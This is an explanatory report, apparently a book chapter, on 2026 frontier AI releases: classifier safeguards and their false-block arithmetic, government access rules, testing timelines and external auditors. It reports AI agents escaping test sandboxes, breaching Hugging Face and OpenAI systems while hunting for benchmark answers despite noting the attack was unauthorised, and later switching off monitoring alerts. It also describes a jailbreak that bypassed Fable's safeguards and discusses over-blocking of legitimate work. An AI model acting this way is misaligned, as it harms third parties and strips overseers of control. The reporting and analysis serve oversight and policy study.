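The later figures describe changes, and what they measure is not always clear. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives 85% as the fall in all biology-related transfers, while the September announcement gives it as the fall in transfers of harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the September wording is accurate, the change helped nurses and biology students but did little for laboratory scientists. That fits the rest of the August post, in which Anthropic admits that Fable still can't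 be used for professional biology research or drug development. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then the newer Opus 5.

The 60% figure for cybersecurity is similarly ambiguous. In one paragraph of the September announcement it refers to false alarms, and in another to all interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the improvement came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not supposed to do, rather than from better detection. Anthropic measured the improvement against the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If these included the stricter July classifier, the improvement since the June launch is smaller than 60%.

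BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes the 55% figure for version 5.2 as a cut in unnecessary blocks, while Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes it as a cut in blocks generally. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent if most blocked requests are legitimate, which there is reason to expect.

### An illustration with a million requests

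The base-rate problem that affected OpenAI's GPT-2 detector also applies here, and the developer has the added difficulty of deciding how strict to make its classifier. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 999,000 are legitimate. The developer can run the classifier at a strict setting or a looser one.

| Illustrative numbers | Strict setting | Looser setting |
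|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests missed | 5% | 10% |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 1% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 900 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,990 | 3,996 |
| Legitimate share of all blocked requests | 91% | 82% |

At the strict setting, the classifier correctly classifies 95% of harmful requests and 99% of legitimate ones, but more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are legitimate because legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. For half of its blocks to be correct, harmful requests would have to make up slightly more than 1% of all traffic, about ten times the 0.1% assumed here.

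The looser setting allows 5,994 more legitimate requests and 50 more harmful ones, or about 120 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful requests could do. If a typical one produces clumsy malware that the attacker could have found elsewhere, interrupting 120 programmers may well do more harm than letting it through. But if one could help someone make a biological weapon, blocking it matters more than any plausible number of annoyed users. Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch for this reason.

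Anthropic calls the legitimate requests that it blocks on purpose a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers also stop many that are probably harmless. The company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It says the alternative for biology was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a better filter. Withholding the model from biologists let other users, such as programmers and accountants, have it earlier.

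A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. Before the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the example, if such work cut wrongly blocked requests by 60% with no additional misses, total blocks would fall by 55%, because nearly all of them were wrong. Anthropic claims this kind of improvement for version 5.2, but outsiders can't check the claim because the company has given no rate of missed attacks.

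Some legitimate work would remain blocked even if the classifier never made a mistake. The drug captopril, which treats high blood pressure, came out of research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that flags a request to isolate such a toxin has labeled it correctly, but the request doesn't show whether a pharmacologist or a poisoner sent it. The owner of the web shop who wants to attack her own site faces the same problem. More training data will not help either of them much, so the developer has to check who is making the request.

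### What the public product loses

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. That gap is wider than the 0.7 points between the 5.2 versions on scientific work. Command-line work often involves servers, passwords and permissions, so cyber classifiers plausibly interfere with it more often.

The safeguards also intervened in OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use. Anthropic counted each interrupted task as a failure for Fable but does not say how many tasks were interrupted. Fable 5.1 still beat every earlier Claude model in the comparison, so the interruptions can't have been very common.

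The two products differ most on subjects where Anthropic gives a score only for Mythos. These are the main ones for version 5.2, next to Opus 5.5, the company's cheaper general model, tested without its safeguards:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws again) | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
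| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

A member of the public who asks Fable 5.2 for this kind of work will often get an answer from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which are both older than Opus 5.5. The table doesn't include those two models, so it doesn't show how far they fall short of Mythos 5.2. A security team with verified access to Opus 5.5 is not far behind one using Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 found about 10% more of the known flaws, and Mediasat points out a footnote in which Anthropic rates the two models as roughly equal on its other cyber evaluations. By November, having the safeguards lifted on a recent model mattered more to a defender than having access to Mythos in particular.

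The transfers can also make research harder to reproduce. A scientist who runs the same analysis twice may get one answer from Fable and another from Opus, for instance because a small change in wording triggered the classifier. IntuitionLabs advises research teams to log the exact model and every transfer, and to repeat important analyses.

### OpenAI trains the refusal into the model

OpenAI had begun to sort its users in a similar way in May 2026, when it launched Daybreak, its cyber defence programme. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes the levels above ordinary GPT-5.5. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, for work such as reviewing code or analysing malware. The most permissive level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was a preview for specialised jobs such as authorised mock attacks, and came with stronger identity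 checks and account controls.

Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* that the next generation, GPT-5.6, came in three variants and went first to a group of approved partners in late June. It refused advanced cyber requests mainly because of its training.

Because the safeguards run outside the model, every Fable 5 user benefited at once when Anthropic rewrote its biology filter in August, with no change to the model. OpenAI needs more training to change a refusal it has trained into a model's parameters, but such a refusal does not depend on a separate program detecting the request. The two companies differ in emphasis, since OpenAI also uses outer safeguards and Anthropic also trains its models to refuse.

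OpenAI had more capability to restrict in GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. In tests without the public product's safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws during testing and used them in attacks, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.

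Paying ChatGPT users can't use most of the advanced capabilities. The public version reviews code for security problems but refuses more advanced requests, such as one for a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced capabilities from its first testers to Daybreak Blue users. In Astra's first days, a researcher who needed code to convince a vendor that a flaw was real would therefore have got none from it unless she was one of those testers. With Fable, an older model would at least have attempted her request.

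Axios reported that the first organisations to get Astra were in the Daybreak Access programme. OpenAI limited the release partly for security. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra is "a very large model" and that starting small would also give OpenAI time to add computing capacity.

Astra brought another source of interruptions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI added monitoring that can stop the model when it seems to be doing something unauthorised, whatever the user asked for. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI admits these checks can also pause legitimate work. A customer can now be interrupted because a harmless request looks dangerous, or because the model carries it out in a way that does. The arithmetic of the example applies to both kinds of interruption.

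In November Anthropic loosened the safeguards on its public model, while OpenAI tightened its own. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber for vetted customers. The headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research in scope, which suggests that OpenAI was as concerned about the model going out of scope as about who was using it. Four days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with looser public filters. On 17 November OpenAI, having shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards than before. OpenAI says these restrict some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing, according to TecAdmin's release roundup (2026), which advises security teams to look at Mythos 5.2 or Daybreak instead.

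OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, an everyday model at a quarter of Astra's price. OpenAI rates both as Critical in cybersecurity. Sol came only eleven weeks after the first model rated Critical. An attacker who gets past Sol's safeguards would not have to pay flagship prices, so OpenAI has good reason to make those safeguards strict, even if that hinders some defenders.

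### Google's short head starts

Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). TecAdmin dates the release to 13 October. If the restriction ended then, it lasted about two weeks. Google gave cyber defenders a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable reasoning model, in late October and opened the model to everyone on 10 November.

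A preview of this kind gives defenders exclusive use of a model for a limited time, whereas Mythos permanently differs in what it will do for them. In Carbon's case, defenders had roughly two weeks. Serious bugs also took an average of two weeks to patch, according to Anthropic's figures for Glasswing, so a defender who found one on the first day might only just have had it fixed by the time everyone else could use the model. Even then, most users would not yet have installed the update.

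## Governments and outside evaluators get access before the public, 2026

On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give federal agencies access to their most advanced models before partners. Participation is voluntary, but within four weeks the administration had taken one company's models off the market and limited another's launch.

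### The order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it next.

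Under the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", and the public normally waits for the partner phase as well. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the delay before a model reaches the open market can therefore exceed 30 days. News reports, including the Los Angeles Times's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

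An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq's legal commentary *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the cut a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that such a requirement would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

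Mondaq also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

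Other parts of the order address weaknesses in Project Glasswing. Agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must also form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. Glasswing's volunteer maintainers lacked this kind of help.

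### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, the White House went over the text with selected companies, which had already seen a draft and sent back changes. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the companies could not scan or photograph the final version, so they now have to follow it largely from memory.

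Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from people who attended these meetings. They told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source said the government in effect expects companies to recognize such a model when they are making one.

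During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is limited. Axios does not specify whose employees. Limiting only government staff would be an ordinary precaution against leaks, but if the rule also covers the developer's staff, the review would interrupt internal use of the model for up to a month, which would be a much bigger concession by the company.

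Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The government then tests roughly what customers will get, but the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. The review therefore does little about theft, sabotage or misuse inside the company, which METR had warned about in early 2025.

The framework excludes open models, so their developers avoid a review, but the government does not examine the one kind of model that nobody can withdraw after release. Smaller and open-source labs also told Fortune (2026) that the arrangement could entrench closed models that customers see as "government-approved".

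*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders cannot learn the criteria, which companies are involved, or the reasons for a decision. Keeping the cyber test secret makes sense because developers could train their models to pass a published one, but that reason does not apply to the rules about who qualifies as a trusted partner.

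The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the documents and sued to get them. In September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed unanswered questions about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

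### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

The government took its most forceful step before any of this existed. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June. In the weeks before that launch, federal testers, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack the model's safeguards.

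Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. These rules usually govern the sale of goods and technology abroad, but they can also treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". The directive therefore covered foreign nationals living in the country, including Anthropic's own employees, so it applied to internal use as well as sales.

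The order did not require a general shutdown, as the CADE Project notes in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic still switched both models off for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said this was the only way to ensure compliance. Presumably it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls for this.

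The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials how to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, the technique from the Amazon report. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a broader worry in Washington that military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

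Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so if one were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a frontier model.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former chief security officer of Facebook, supported Anthropic on the facts. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, and called it about the dumbest thing an administration trying to beat China could do. The Los Angeles Times reported that a broad group of security experts also criticised the government.

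Stamos's estimate of opinion in his industry is informal, and he works for an AI security company. His comparison with other models is better evidence, because anyone with access to those models can check it, and Anthropic reported the same result for its older Opus 4.8. The government could still have feared that a technique shown on easy flaws would also work on hard ones that only Fable could find, but it has published no evidence of this. Anthropic later built a classifier that blocks the technique. That is weak evidence that the technique was dangerous, because Anthropic had good reason to fix even a harmless weakness while its product was off the market.

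The legal basis was also doubtful. A Harvard Law Review blog essay argues that the deemed-export theory fits poorly, because a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The department could instead have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model parameters.

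### The models return in reverse order

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 companies and institutions would get it, many of them from the Fortune 500. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* that the administration did not publicly explain how it chose them. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5.

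Mythos 5, the version with fewer cyber safeguards, therefore came back first. This suggests that officials trusted a list of known American users more than any filter. If they were mainly concerned about the quality of Fable's safeguards, the order is hard to explain, since Mythos 5 lacks the ones the jailbreak evaded. Anthropic used the same reasoning for Glasswing, but now the government had a say in who was on the list.

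The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The public had had access to the model for three days before losing it for nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his staff had spent that time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick listed what Anthropic had promised in return. The company would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Anthropic's promise to involve the government in its launches remained in effect after the suspension ended.

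### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 customers

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June, but the government asked for a limited preview. Sam Altman announced the change as "bad news", and OpenAI instead gave the model to about 20 unnamed customers.

The Los Angeles Times describes the customers as approved by the Trump administration. In its own announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. That is not the same as asking for approval, but Altman also said that he did not like the idea of the government picking the customers, which suggests that officials did more than receive the information.

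OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. But it acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and said it was therefore pairing stronger safeguards with a phased release. This reasoning supports some kind of preview, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had intended to skip one until the government asked.

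The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and calls the export controls an implicit threat to every later release. OpenAI has not given this as a reason, but with a finished model it had a lot to lose by refusing.

OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", and it called the preview a temporary step towards wider availability within weeks. Altman accepted that a model like this needs extensive safety testing but objected to officials deciding who may buy it. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

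In these two cases, officials withdrew two models and restricted a third before they had written the August framework's rules for voluntary review.

### Voluntary review or licensing

On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in effect created an involuntary preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August. Its main worry is that a president could abuse secret rules to give one party's campaign early access to a model and deny it to the other, or to hold back a company's launch while a favoured competitor goes ahead. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration's dispute with Anthropic makes them somewhat more plausible.

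The center accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Even in its protest of 12 June, Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favours limited government, rejects that kind of power because it expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It would prefer labs to voluntarily share new models with the government's testing institute a few weeks before release. That would need no new law, but officials could not stop a launch they considered dangerous without something like the June directive.

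### What the restrictions meant abroad

The June directive restricted access by nationality. It barred German programmers in both Berlin and San Francisco, for example, but not their American colleagues. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so all of them lost access.

Access to the GPT-5.6 preview depended on the customer. There was no reported nationality rule, but the Foundation for American Innovation describes the recipients as a small set of US companies. Businesses outside the United States, and nearly all those inside it, could not get access before 9 July.

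Foreign operators of critical infrastructure were affected longer than ordinary customers. Anthropic had extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries on 2 June and given partners Mythos 5 a week later. Partners lost the model after three days under the directive, although it did not cover Anthropic's other models. When access was partially restored in late June, only US organisations were included. The department's final letter removed the licence requirement, including for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In July and again in September, however, Anthropic still offered Mythos to a set of US organisations. An Indian bank could by then legally receive the model, but it was not in that set.

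Allied governments also need early access if they want to test models themselves. According to PPC Land, the European Commission confirmed on 1 June, the day before Trump signed the order, that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments can be "trusted partners" under the framework, and Conner asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with them at all. Britain's institute still tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so some sharing continued.

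### Evaluators as early users

Government testers and independent evaluators are among the first outsiders to use a new model. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, and other leading developers joined later. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn, when the administration began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

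The center's $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had no permanent leader in November. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could politicize the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more attention and money.

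The public now learns less from the center's early access. In June the administration told the center to pause public reports on the models it reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

Testers need a helpful-only version of a model to measure what it can do, but they need the safeguards switched on to find out whether the public product is safe. Before Fable 5 launched, testers tried to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic's June statement does not mention whether the British and American testers also had the model without its classifiers. This matters because thousands of hours spent attacking safeguards reveal little about what an attacker could do after getting past them.

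### How long the testing lasts

Michael Chen, who blogs as miclchen, collected published testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. These are some of his entries:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
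| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card and METR's report. They may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

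The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Only the evaluation of GPT-5 came close, with METR receiving a first version on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and working on it for three weeks. The US order sets a maximum of 30 days, or about 21 business days, but no minimum. That maximum is seven times as long as the British institute had for Opus 4.6.

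A short testing period can prevent an outside evaluator from giving a formal assessment. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic described its arrangement with outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

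The testing periods in the collection aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish that testing has shrunk from months to days. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and for GPT-4o the comparable period was about two and a half months. Those figures run from when a large group of testers began to when the product came out, and the system cards don't state how long any one expert had the model. The later entries mostly describe a single organisation's work.

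Chen did much of the research with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to consult the original documents. His GPT-4 entry matches OpenAI's system card. He included only models with a published duration, so companies that don't disclose one are missing, and some of them may allow more or less time. Evaluators who get access a week before launch may not test for the whole week, and the version they test may differ from the one customers get. The collection supports the claim that several prominent evaluations took a week or less, but it can't establish what is typical.

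### Assessors inside OpenAI

Even with four weeks of access to a nearly finished model, evaluators learn little about how the company trained it or uses it internally. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges followed the revelations about the attack on Hugging Face.

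On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of work on models during training and internal use. Depending on the task, the organisations' staff may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and speak to some researchers. The blogger thezvi, who went through the terms, welcomed the choice of organisations but not the conditions.

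Apollo Research has the most fully described role. Six of its people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. They will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests cannot provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

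METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as an example. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

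Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, has six weeks to judge how good and complete OpenAI's alignment tests are. The two organisations plan an eight-week follow-up in early 2027, covering more models and including information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi considers this closer to contract work than to an independent check.

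### What the assessors may publish

Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect what readers can judge.

Conversations with employees are more restricted. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. But if its agreed access doesn't cover the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, readers will learn only that Apollo could not reach a conclusion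 on some point.

Transluce may not share results on purely internal models with the public. Those findings would have been especially useful because the public cannot test these models itself.

### The September pledge and the November terms

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably make employees hesitate to report anything damaging.

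Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still thinks the work is worth doing and hopes it will lead to better access.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers called the programme a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. They have a dispute with the company, but they also know first-hand how it deals with outside evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors really have employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". thezvi expects the firings to make remaining staff more careful about what they tell the assessors.

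OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, described the access as deep and focused on what matters most for testing important safety claims. Four months with checkpoints and training data is far more access than any outside tester in Chen's collection had. That makes the reply a fair defence of the programme as a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised something else in September.

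OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed this one-page voluntary agreement on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

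These deadlines also apply to Anthropic, whose September pledge was the model for Altman's. Anthropic could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, but it would fulfil its pledge only if the auditor could see what an employee sees.

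## Unreleased models cause harm and internal rules tighten, July to November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. (An agent is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own.) The agents mainly responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several new research models that it did not intend to release. One of them, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove the July attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In early July, the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it. From 11 to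 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then targeted OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster there. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

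Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what this meant, and OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs.

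Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, found that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident came from those 198. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead anyway. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

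Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Sol had become generally available on 9 July, two days before the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began. Customers had a version with more safeguards, so the test's weak safeguards probably contributed to the harm, along with the unreleased model's abilities.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models, too, had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that an internal model was involved, along with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

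### The predictions of 2025 after July

METR had argued in January 2025 that a test just before release can come too late, and the attack confirmed this. A developer may never run a pre-release test on a model it doesn't plan to release. But METR's minimum remedy, testing for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were taking such a test when it happened. Capability tests can be dangerous and need their own safeguards.

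Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research had expected companies to keep some advanced systems for themselves, as OpenAI did with its research model. They had also expected companies to do this with models that speed up their own research. The attack isn't evidence that OpenAI kept its model private for that reason, since a company can keep an experimental model private because it isn't a finished product.

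Their central worry was scheming, and the events of July only partly support it. The agents gained more access inside OpenAI than anyone had given them. However, OpenAI classes their behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. The agents described this behaviour openly in their written reasoning, but nobody read it in time. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and the main training runs, and did not cover every test in which a model had tools.

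A later finding comes closer to the scheming scenario. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to California's attorney general, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This shows that the agents were able to hide, but not that any of them had a long-term plan to do so.

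METR's point about secrecy also held up, because Hugging Face had to defend itself against a model it could not have known existed. These events did not test the other predictions from 2025: an outsider stealing an internal model's parameters, an employee misusing such a model, or a misaligned model tampering with its successor's training.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

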